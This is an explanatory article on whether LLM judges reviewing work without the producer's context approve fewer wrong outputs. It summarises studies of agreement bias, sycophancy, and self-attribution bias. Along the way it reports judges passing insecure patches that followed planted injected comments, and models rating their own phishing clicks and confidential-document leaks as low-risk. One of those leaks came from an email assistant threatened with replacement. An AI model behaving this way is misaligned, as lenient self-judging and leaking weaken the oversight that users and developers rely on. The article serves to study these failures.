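# Cold-read evaluation by judge models and its effect on agreement bias

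## What a cold read is and how agreement bias is measured

A judge model is a language model that grades, approves or criticises an output, usually one written by another language model. It may return a score, a preference between two candidates, or an accept or reject decision. The producer is the model or agent whose work the judge assesses. A cold read is a judgement made without the producer's context, meaning the conversation, intermediate reasoning, drafts and stated justifications behind the output. In an informed read, the judge sees some or all of that context. Judge models often pass work that is wrong. Some engineers now recommend cold reads as a remedy, on the theory that a judge will be harder to persuade if it never sees the producer's case for its own work.

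Judge models spread because they cost far less than human graders. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, described two established uses: scoring models on benchmarks, and supplying rewards in training, where each update pushes a model towards whatever the judge rates highly. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, add decisions about which models are ready to deploy. In software, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, advises users of its coding agent Claude Code to have a fresh instance review a change before they treat the task as done. Judges also vet agents' actions in advance. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a mode in which a model approves or blocks the agent's riskier commands became standard on four of the company's plans in August 2026. Leniency does more harm in some of these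 uses than in others. An inflated benchmark score can be corrected later, but a reward for wrong answers shapes the next model, and it may be impossible to recover a deleted database.

### What a judge can see

Suppose a producer has fixed a bug in the checkout code of an online shop. Its judge could see any of the following, from least to most:

1. The output alone: the changed lines of code.
2. The task: the bug report, in which a customer complains of paying tax twice.
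3. The source material, which is whatever the output had to respect: the surrounding code, the tax rules, the project's tests. For a system that answers questions from documents, it would be the retrieved passages.
4. The producer's explanation: a note that the duplicate call is gone and every test passes.
5. The whole session, with its abandoned attempts, its tool results and the user's remarks along the way.
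6. Other reviewers' verdicts, such as two earlier approvals.

A read counts as informed once the judge sees anything after the third item. A cold judge may have the task and the source material, and it usually needs them. Guerra and colleagues measured how much a reference can matter by asking judges to rate answers of known correctness from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32 when the judges couldn't see the benchmark's correct answer. Showing it to them changed the averages to 4.90 and 1.60, which more than doubled the gap. The sixth item, a reviewer's verdict, fits the scheme awkwardly because it comes after the work and so isn't part of the producer's context. A careful cold read still leaves it out because it can sway a judge in a similar way.

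Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working system whose classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. The system withholds the agent's own prose, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool results, which might carry hostile instructions. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse on a test set of actions that had gone beyond what users authorised. With the commands alone, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The engineers attributed the gain from hiding the prose partly to the agent's framing having less influence and partly to the shorter transcript being easier to read. The second explanation does not involve persuasion, and the comparison cannot separate it from the first.

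### Independence of context and independence of model

People who recommend an "independent" reviewer may mean independence of context or independence of model. Independence of context means that the judge works in a fresh session and does not see the producer's conversation, though it may run on the same weights (the numbers in the network set by training). Independence of model means that the judge has different weights and different training. For example, a model that reviews its own work in a new session has independence of context but not of model, and the reverse is true of another company's model that reads the full transcript.

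Course slides from the University of Texas at Austin match each kind of check to a different problem. When a builder re-checks its work, its earlier diagnosis anchors it, and starting fresh from the finished artefact addresses this. A blind spot shared by a whole model family needs a different model to challenge it. A companion set of slides notes that a new context is "not automatically smarter" and is valuable because it carries no sunk cost or prior approval.

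Different models can also be more or less independent of one another. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting among judge models did not reliably raise accuracy, because their votes were not independent. Developers who switch to an outside reviewer tend to change the context, the model and the instructions together. The instructions matter because a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, according to Anthropic's guide. If the new reviewer catches more errors, only an experiment that varies these factors separately can establish which one caused the increase.

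### Agreement bias and its possible causes

Agreement bias is a judge's tendency to approve wrong outputs more often than the evidence it sees warrants. *Beyond Consensus* (2025), which calls it "agreeableness bias", measured over-approval by having judges assess feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The skew was milder in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judge models, where accepting a wrong answer accounted for roughly 60–65% of the three best judges' errors.

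Three narrower biases can contribute to agreement bias. Sycophancy is shifting an answer or verdict towards a view that someone in the conversation has expressed. Self-attribution bias is rating the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the judge's own. Self-preference is rating one's own outputs above others of equal quality. Ye and colleagues called it self-enhancement and listed it among twelve biases of judge models.

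A cold read could in principle remove the first two, because both depend on something in the conversation. Sycophancy requires a stated view to agree with, though the task itself can still contain one, such as "I'm fairly sure the parser is fine" in the bug report or a confident comment in the code. Self-attribution bias requires a conversation that presents the judge as the author. A fresh session changes where the work appears in the conversation. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) summarises earlier work by Khullar and colleagues in which that position produced the effect and a label of authorship alone did not.

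Self-preference should survive a cold read. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe it as a matter of familiarity, and a model's own prose remains familiar to it in an empty session. Some leniency also does not come from the producer's context. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) put sample verdicts into the judge's own instructions. When the samples leaned towards acceptance, the judge accepted 20–30 percentage points more answers than human consensus did, and agreed with people no better. When they leaned equally towards rejection, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the consensus. A cold read would not change those instructions or this asymmetry.

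### Why it might work, and why it might not

The argument for the cold read is that it avoids anchoring. A language model continues the text it is given, so if that text already contains a diagnosis, a fix and a claim that the fix works, agreement is the continuation that fits best. A cold read leaves that text out, so the judge model has no earlier conclusions to stay consistent with.

Guerra and colleagues compare this precaution to a long-standing one in medicine. In many clinical trials, the person who assesses a patient's outcome does not know which treatment the patient received, because expectations could bias the assessment. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies of whether this makes a difference. Comparisons within a single trial, such as those where blinded and unblinded assessors rate the same outcome, are the closest match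 to comparing a cold and an informed read of one output. In three studies covering 83 trials, such comparisons for yes-or-no outcomes found that unblinded assessment made treatments look better, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.86 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.92; below 1 means that the unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit). Comparisons between different trials are less reliable. The one such study of assessors that adjusted for other differences between trials found no detectable effect, with a ratio of 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22). Blinding therefore probably helps by a modest amount, judging by the within-trial comparisons, which best isolate its effect.

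The analogy is weak in two places. First, hiding the name of the treatment removes no evidence of how the patient is doing, but hiding a producer's explanation may remove facts that the judge needs. Second, a judge that is a fresh session of the producer's own model still has the same weights, which is the main argument against the cold read. It is like a treating doctor who assesses the patient after forgetting the treatment but keeping every opinion that led to it. If the producer made its mistake because the model had learned something false about tax law, a new session will have the same false information.

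### Telling strictness from skill

To measure agreement bias, researchers need outputs whose correctness they already know. They can then compute the true approval rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the judge approves, and the false approval rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that it approves. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses "false-accept rate" in much the same sense as the latter. The overall share of approvals cannot replace these two rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that a judge that calls everything correct gives every system a perfect score, whatever its real accuracy.

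The false approval rate cannot stand alone either, because a judge can lower it just by approving less of everything. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates the two possibilities. It treats the judge as an observer who receives some amount of evidence that an output is correct. Correct outputs yield more of it on average and wrong ones less, and the two bell curves overlap. The judge approves whatever lies above a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas. With approval as the "yes" response they read:

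d' = z(true approval rate) − z(false approval rate)

c = −[z(true approval rate) + z(false approval rate)] / 2

Discriminability, d', is the distance between the two curves in units of their spread. It measures how well the judge tells correct outputs from wrong ones, however strict the judge is. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive for a strict judge and negative for a lenient one. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a standard bell curve; z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.27) is about −0.61. Some researchers, including Chen and colleagues, count rejecting an error as the "yes", which flips the sign of c but doesn't change d'.

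Now let an informed judge and a cold judge each read the same 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs.

| | Informed judge | Cold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs approved | 90 | 75 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 50 | 27 |
| d' | about 1.28 | about 1.28 |
| c | about −0.64 | about −0.03 |
| Right verdicts out of 200 | 140 | 148 |

With the cold judge, false approvals fall by 23 points and approvals of correct outputs fall by 15. d' is 1.28 for both judges (1.28 − 0 for the informed judge and 0.67 + 0.61 for the cold one), so only c has changed. False approvals fall because the cold judge is stricter, not because it is better at telling right from wrong.

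Accuracy still rises, from 70% to 74%, because the cold judge's threshold happens to be close to the midpoint, which is the best place for it when half the outputs are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. If 90% of the outputs were correct, the informed judge would be more accurate, at 86% compared with 75% for the cold judge. The definition of agreement bias includes "more often than the evidence warrants" because a lenient threshold is a bias only relative to how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

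An unchanged d' is harder to establish than a changed c. With 100 outputs of each kind, and assuming the two judges' verdicts are independent, the 95% interval around the difference in d' would extend about 0.56 in either direction, twice the margin for c, so a moderate improvement could go undetected. The formulas also assume that the two bell curves have equal spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends testing that assumption, because if it fails, a d' calculated from a single pair of rates can change when only the threshold has moved.

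Real judges show this pattern. Mazaheri and Mazaheri asked three models to check mathematical solutions, and in one condition placed a finished audit and repair of a different problem earlier in the conversation. The threshold moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations of model and wording. Thirteen of those shifts survived statistical correction, but no change in d' survived it. The leniency helped here, because most of the false alarms they checked by hand were mistakes by the judge. Chen and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction. Their five judges audited restaurant recommendations accompanied by increasingly elaborate accounts of how the producer had checked its work. The judges caught at least 99% of the planted errors throughout, but the most susceptible judge went from wrongly rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Hiding the account from that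 judge would have made it approve more. The evidence against each bad recommendation was always in the material provided, so the result does not extend to errors that a judge has to search for.

If a cold read changes only c, a developer who just wants a stricter judge can leave the session as it is and rewrite the prompt, which is much easier. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs and found that a longer, more detailed prompt cut the leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4% at comparable accuracy. Changing the judge model also shifted leniency by 23.2 points on average and accuracy by 1.2.

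## Reviewing in a new session instead of the session that wrote the work

The simplest cold read is a new session of the same model. The idea followed disappointing attempts to have models check their work in the session where they had done it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again, with no outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on a common-sense test fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Earlier papers had reported gains, but their procedure stopped correcting as soon as the answer matched the answer key, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. The failure was one of discriminability rather than leniency, because the model could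 not tell which of its answers were wrong. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the maths problems, and when it changed its answer, it more often turned a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse.

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways for a model to check its own draft. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the draft's claims, answers them, and revises. In the joint variant, it writes and answers the questions in one pass with the draft in view. In the factored variant, it answers each question in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft. Factored checking did better on all four tests, but the gains over joint checking were modest. The share of correct items rose from 0.29 to 0.32 on lists drawn from the Wikidata database and from 0.15 to 0.22 on harder lists from Wikipedia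 categories. An accuracy score for short factual answers rose from 0.46 to 0.48, and one for biographies from 60.8 to 63.7. On the Wikidata lists, the score without checking was 0.17, so most of the improvement came with the joint variant. The factored method also hides more than a cold read does. A cold judge sees the claim it is checking, but a model asked "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" does not. When the checking questions contained the claim and asked for a yes or no, factored precision on the category lists fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

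### Cross-Context Review

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether it matters if a model reviews a whole piece of work in a new session or in the session that produced it. Song expected the conversation that produced the work to anchor the reviewer. To support this, Song cited the "blind spot" described in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), where models miss errors in their own output that they correct in text from elsewhere.

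Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 30 artefacts in Korean, consisting of ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in all: a false fact, an internal contradiction, a problem with the intended environment, a passage likely to mislead a reader and an omission. For example, it made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days, and changed a talk to credit OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created. The same model reviewed every artefact three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

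| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | The whole production conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Same session, second look | The conversation and its own first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Fresh session with the prompt | The original request and the artefact | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Fresh session, artefact only | The artefact | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |

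Recall is the share of the planted errors that a reviewer found. Precision is the share of its findings that matched a planted error. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are. Song calculated all three for each review and then averaged them.

These figures come from the paper's second version, which leaves out one same-session run. Song averaged each artefact's F1 over the remaining runs and compared the artefact-only review with each of the other three. He used Holm's method to correct the p-values for the three comparisons. The artefact-only review beat the second look in the same session (p = 0.004). It did not reliably beat a single review in the same session (p = 0.26) or the fresh review with the prompt (p = 0.057).

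Both fresh-session reviews are cold reads, since a cold judge may still have the task. One scored a little above the ordinary same-session review and the other a little below, and their average of 26.2 is slightly lower than the same-session score of 27.1. The fresh review with the prompt differs from the same-session review only in the session, since both keep the request in view. It scored 3.3 points lower, although Song did not test that difference.

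The same-session reviewer raised more objections per artefact than the artefact-only reviewer (5.6 against 4.5) and found slightly more of the planted errors. This is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because a reviewer made too agreeable by the old conversation should object less and miss more. The artefact-only reviewer had a slightly higher F1 because it raised fewer false alarms (3.1 per artefact against 4.2). The most favourable result for the cold read is that it caught 40% of the errors Song had classed as critical, compared with 32% in the same session, but it caught fewer of the major and minor ones. Song did not test any of these differences by severity.

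### Why the first version's claim failed

The paper's first version made the stronger claim that a fresh review of the artefact alone beats every alternative and that this ranking holds in all three runs. The scores for each run contradict this claim.

| F1 (%) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artefact only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Same session | 25.7 | 28.6 | 19.4 (excluded) |
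| Fresh session with the prompt | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 |
| Same session, second look | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 |

The artefact-only review ranked first only in run 1. Song ran significance tests only on that run, where the artefact-only review led the same-session review by 11.5 points (p = 0.008). In run 2, the same-session review led by 3.6 points.

Song also found that the reviewers' raw output no longer exists, because the session managing the experiment had transcribed each review into a structured file. For the third same-session run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appear word for word in the script that wrote those files, so nobody can confirm that a reviewer produced them. Song dropped that run, the worst of the three, which raised the same-session average from 24.5 to 27.1. With it included, all three comparisons would have been significant, the two weaker ones at p = 0.043. Dropping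 it weakened the evidence for the paper's thesis, which is some reason to trust the decision. The other runs have the same gap in their records, and Song describes them as "unverified rather than known to be clean".

Even the surviving result depends mostly on run 1. The artefact-only review beat the second look by 18.5 points in run 1, by 2.5 in run 2 and not at all in run 3, so nearly nine-tenths of the average gap comes from the first run. The test treats the 30 artefacts as independent, so its p-value of 0.004 does not account for anything peculiar to the whole of run 1, which would have raised many of the scores together.

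The second look was also a repeat review, while the fresh review was a first one, so the two differ in more than their session. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had the model review the same artefacts in two separate fresh sessions, where the second reviewer knew nothing of the first. F1 was 0.376 for one review and 0.263 for the two combined. Part of that drop occurs because pooling two lists also pools their false alarms. Still, reviewing twice lowered the score without any shared conversation, so the old session may not explain the second look's worse result.

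The second look's prompt may also have lowered its score. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a later paper on the same artefacts, gives the instructions specified for each condition. The second-look prompt told the reviewer to concentrate on parts it had not pointed out before. A reviewer that follows this instruction will leave out errors it has already reported, and it will get no credit for them if only the second list is scored. Consistent with this, the second look produced about as many findings as the first (5.5 against 5.6) but matched fewer planted errors.

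### Language, scoring and the planted errors

The artefacts and the answer key were in Korean. According to the second version of *Cross-Context Review*, the same-session reviewers continued in Korean and the fresh-session reviewers switched to English. English might have helped, because the model probably reasons best in it, or hurt, because the scoring program compared keywords in the findings with Korean text. Song argues that language cannot fully explain the result, since the fresh review with the prompt was also in English and did worse. The later paper weakens this argument. Song reports there that in run 1, where the artefact-only condition had its large lead, 20 of its 30 reviews were in English, while reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean.

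The scoring program gave points for naming the right line, sharing keywords with the answer key and choosing the right type of error, and it accepted any finding that reached two points. An exact line match earned three, so a reviewer could get credit for a mistaken complaint about the right line. A reviewer's precision score fell when it reported a real defect that nobody had planted. Song did not check the program's matches by hand in either paper.

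For *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song improved the matching program's handling of Korean word endings. The F1 of the artefact-only review rose from 0.286 to 0.376, which Song attributes to the scoring and not to better reviews. This 9-point rise is six times the 1.5-point difference between the artefact-only review and the same-session one. A matcher that treated Korean and English findings even slightly differently could therefore have produced that difference or hidden a larger one.

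Planting errors lets an experimenter know what reviewers should find, but here it may also have removed the source of bias that a cold read is meant to guard against. Song's run logs indicate that the model inserted the errors in dedicated sessions, after it had written the artefacts. The conversation that produced the business-day calculator would then contain no argument for counting Saturdays. Any relevant reasoning in it would support the correct version, so a reviewer anchored to that conversation would have more reason to notice the error than to defend it. When an error arises naturally, the producer has often justified it, so this experiment is a weak test of whether hiding such justifications helps.

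It also measures error detection, not agreement. Every artefact contained five errors, and Song asked the reviewers to list problems, not to accept or reject the work. Without correct artefacts or verdicts, there are no true or false approval rates from which to calculate d' or c. A reviewer that finds two of the five errors might reject the work or pass it with comments, so F1 doesn't show how often a judge approves bad work.

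In the later paper, Song also measured how far pairs of reviews overlapped, as the share of errors found by either review that were found by both. Two artefact-only reviews overlapped by 52.2% on average, and two same-session reviews by 61.8%. An artefact-only review and a same-session review overlapped by 59.9%, which is within that range, so changing the session and hiding the request did not visibly change which errors the model found. Overlap was lower when the second reviewer was a different model, at 46.1% with GPT-5.4 and 36.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Finding fewer errors in total can also lower overlap, and Song presents these figures as descriptive, not as a test.

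### How a long conversation changes agreement

Studies of sycophancy give more direct evidence that earlier conversation can make a model agree too much, though they concern advice and factual claims rather than the review of finished work. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks. Each built up a conversation of about 34,000 tokens on average. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the writer had done something wrong.

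Without any earlier conversation, the share of sycophantic responses ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding a student's conversation raised the share by 25 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4. A short profile of the student, drawn from the same conversation, had a much larger effect on some models, raising the share by 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have mattered more than the information. Neither the conversation nor the profile significantly changed the share for GPT-5.1.

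Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the student. Random chats about factual and writing tasks added 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If length alone has this effect, any long session would be a poor place to judge work. The Llama figure is less reliable because the researchers excluded more than half of the random conversations, in which the model produced gibberish.

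A larger experiment suggests that conversation length by itself is a minor cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to draw agreement, and counted agreement as inappropriate only when the claim called for correction. Placing a profile that matched the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Conversation that revealed a personality also raised it, even when the personality was someone else's. A long stretch of generic analytical conversation lowered it slightly. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because averages over 14 models can hide a few that react to length.

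On medical questions in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), 6.99% of responses in multi-turn conversations were sycophantic, compared with 2.53% in single-turn ones. The rate varied far more between models than between formats, ranging from 0.41% to 14.12% across models in multi-turn conversations.

This suggests that, for a reviewer, the content of the old session matters more than its size. A session in which the user has said what they hope for, or praised the design twice, contains the kind of social cues that raised agreement in these experiments. A coding agent's session may consist mostly of file contents and test output, which is closer to the generic text that barely changed agreement. A new session should help more in the first case. This is an extrapolation, since none of these studies tested models on approving or rejecting work.

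### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Song's four conditions on a model from late 2026. *When Does a Second Model Help?* comes closest, but it tested its new reviewers (GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models) only in fresh sessions and took its same-session scores from the old Opus 4.6 records. The best new reviewer reached an F1 of 32.3%, not significantly above the 28.6% of the artefact-only review. Song also reanalysed published results from a different error-detection benchmark and concluded that they neither replicated nor contradicted the paper's main comparison between same-model and different-model reviewers.

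Results from one model may not carry over to another. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each review its own draft, and the outcomes were opposite. The paper suggests that one model checks its work more than the other before handing over a draft, which leaves less for a review to catch.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. They ran seven coding models on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs. In some runs the agent had to recheck its own work before finishing. In others a separate critic started in a fresh context, examined the result and sent its findings back for repair. Across eight versions of the self-check, the change in the share of tasks solved ranged from +0.7 to +6.0 percentage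 points on Terminal-Bench and from −0.5 to +6.2 on SWE-bench. Four versions of the critic added 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench.

The critic was usually the better choice, and it cost less than the strongest self-checks. But the critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which was not one of the seven models that did the work. Because the comparison changes both the model and the context, it doesn't show whether the fresh session caused the gain.

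A second comparison in the same paper keeps the critic's model the same and varies what the critic sees. In one condition it saw only the task and the agent's changes, and in the other it also saw the full record of the agent's work. Zhang and colleagues repeated this with two sets of instructions, one that started from the task's requirements and one that also used the agent's claims to decide what to check. They added VisualBench, a set of visual and interactive tasks on which human raters compared each result with what the agent produced unaided.

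| Average gain over no added checking | Changes only | Changes and full record |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, requirements first | +6.9 | +9.5 |
| Terminal-Bench, guided by claims | +5.9 | +8.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, requirements first | +6.6 | +3.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, guided by claims | +5.1 | +6.1 |
| VisualBench | +21.2 | +13.2 |
| VisualBench, visual inspection required | +23.8 | +21.6 |

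The coding rows give percentage points of tasks solved, and the VisualBench rows give the raters' net preference. Seeing the full record (right-hand column) helped in three rows and hurt in three, so exposure to the agent's reasoning did not consistently make the critic's reviews worse. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the critic only the requirements and the changes, partly because the full record raised the critic's cost by 29–43% on the two coding benchmarks.

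Unlike many judges, this critic could run its own tests on the agent's work, so it had less need to rely on the agent's claims. The experiment also counted solved tasks rather than verdicts. A critic that read the full record might have approved more bad work and still led to more solved tasks, if the record helped it give better advice about the faults it did report.

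## Judging the same action as one's own turn or as someone else's

Reviewing a patch in a fresh session removes the old conversation, but it also changes whose turn the patch appears in. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's, and the assistant's turns are its own. A patch the model has just written is in an assistant turn, while in a new session the same patch arrives in a user turn, as anyone else's work would. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this change alone affects a judge's verdict. They found that models tended to rate an action as more correct or less risky when it appeared in their own turn.

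### One patch in three places

If a judge had to rate the fix for the shop's checkout code out of 10, Khullar and colleagues would present the fix in one of three formats.

| Format | Where the patch appears | What the user asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | In the user's message, as a proposed patch for the bug | A rating of the patch |
| Previous turn | In an earlier assistant turn | A rating of the patch above |
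| Same turn | In the reply the model is still writing | A patch, then a rating of "your patch" |

The fresh context, a cold read, is the baseline. The previous-turn format gives the judge almost the same information and adds no argument for the patch, so a difference between the two scores should come from the patch's position, not persuasion. To check whether the remaining small differences in wording mattered, the researchers tried baselines in which they asked the judge to be objective or fair, or attributed the patch to another model. The ratings changed little.

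The same-turn format is harder to interpret. The paper defines it as a single response in which the model writes a patch and rates it, but according to its list of limitations, the patches came from runs that did not ask for a rating. If the definition is right, the patches themselves could differ between formats, because a model may write differently when the prompt also asks for a rating.

The judge rates its own output in on-policy evaluation and fixed examples from another model or a person in off-policy evaluation. Experimenters present a fixed example as the judge's previous turn by writing it into the assistant's side of the conversation, which developers call prefilling.

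The main tests covered code and computer use. For correctness, models wrote patches for real SWE-bench bugs that a weaker Llama model had failed to fix, and the projects' own tests determined which patches were right. For security, the researchers planted fake maintainer comments in the source files with instructions to write unsafe code, such as database queries open to attack, and kept only the patches that followed them. The computer-use tests consisted of 200 fixed scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails, and a simulation in which an email assistant under threat of replacement can leak confidential documents. Smaller tests used multiple-choice questions and ethical dilemmas.

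Khullar and colleagues give the number of models as ten but list eleven: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 from Anthropic; Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google; and GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and two open-weight GPT-OSS models from OpenAI. Their ranking of ten models omits GPT-4o, which may explain the discrepancy.

### Telling correct patches from incorrect ones

The researchers measured the judges' skill with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of correct patches approved against the share of incorrect patches approved as the approval threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Like d', AUROC measures skill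 independently of how strict the judge is.

When the judge rated its own patches, AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 with the patch in its previous turn and 0.89 with the patch in the same turn. This means the judge misranked about 1 in 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect patch in a fresh context, 8 in the previous-turn format and 11 in the same-turn format. If the ratings of correct and incorrect patches follow normal distributions with equal spread, d' falls from about 3.3 to 2.0 and 1.7.

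This differs from Mazaheri and Mazaheri's finding that unrelated earlier work in the conversation made judges more lenient without detectably changing d'. Adding a point to every rating would leave AUROC unchanged, because the patches would stay in the same order. Here the ratings of incorrect patches rose more than those of correct ones, so the two groups moved closer together. The scale may account for part of this, because a correct patch that already scores 9 can rise by only one point, while an incorrect patch that scores 3 can rise by seven.

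The paper's text identifies Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but according to one figure caption, GPT-5 wrote all the code and rated it in the on-policy condition, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated it in the off-policy condition. The caption is probably right, since on-policy ratings of GPT-5's code can only come from GPT-5. If so, the figures of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.89 all describe GPT-5 rating its own patches, and comparing them is fair because only the format changes.

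The off-policy figures are less informative. AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and the same-turn format, and Khullar and colleagues contrast this with the on-policy 0.92 and 0.89 to show that tests on another model's code overestimate a judge. But if the caption is right, this contrast also replaces GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4, which may be less prone to the bias. The same-turn figure is also puzzling because, according to the methods section, the paper presents no off-policy results in that format.

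A baseline of 0.99 is also remarkably high for a judge that reads code without running it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Self-Attribution Bias* pointed out that almost all the other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much weaker GPT-5 Nano, and asked whether the dataset was too easy or the ratings carried little information. A judge that separates good patches from bad ones almost perfectly should usually rate the stronger model's patches higher. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

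### Insecure patches and risky actions

Judges were also more lenient towards insecure code when it appeared in their own turn. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction. Every patch in that dataset was unsafe, so there is no approval rate for safe patches to show whether the judges became worse at telling safe patches from unsafe ones or just less strict.

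Some individual ratings reversed completely. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of certain confidential document leaks at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but they happened 5–10 times as often as reversals in the opposite direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, reports a smaller difference. After the researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

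The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do in the code-security test and found no consistent effect on the bias. The bias weakened in some cases, possibly because the conversation keeps the finished patch but drops the reasoning behind it. When more reasoning is dropped, the judge's previous turn looks less like what it actually produced.

### Stating who wrote the patch

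If a judge favours the patch in its own turn because it treats the patch as its own work, telling it that it wrote the patch should have a similar effect. Khullar and colleagues tested this by leaving insecure patches in the user's message and changing only whether the judge, another model or nobody was named as the author. Each judge's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The ratings fell well below that range when the judge had produced the patch earlier in the conversation.

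A newer experiment suggests that labels do have some effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each pick 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then rate the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the ingredients were fixed sentences, no model's writing style could reveal who had chosen them. Selections scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made them. All ten models showed this difference, but it arose in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores under the first label and barely changed them under the second, while GPT-5.5's only change was to lower its scores under the second.

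The two findings report effects of similar size. Half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10, and 0.43 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7. An effect of that size looks negligible in the code experiments because the patch's position had a much larger effect. Labels mattered less when Chae and colleagues repeated their test on research proposals. There, the "own" label added 0.2 points to the overall score on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered the feasibility score. They did not test tasks with right answers, so it is unclear whether labels would make a judge approve more wrong work.

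For a cold read, the safest prompt names no author. Even the seemingly neutral label "another language model" made GPT-5.5 0.34 points harsher than it was with no label.

### Why fixed examples can miss the bias

Developers often test judges off-policy, on a fixed set of examples that they can reuse for every new judge. Khullar and colleagues examined whether such a test would reveal self-attribution bias by having models rate one another's code as well as their own. The gap between previous-turn and fresh-context ratings was largest when the judge had written the code and often vanished when another model had. This is stronger evidence than the AUROC figures because it compares each judge with itself.

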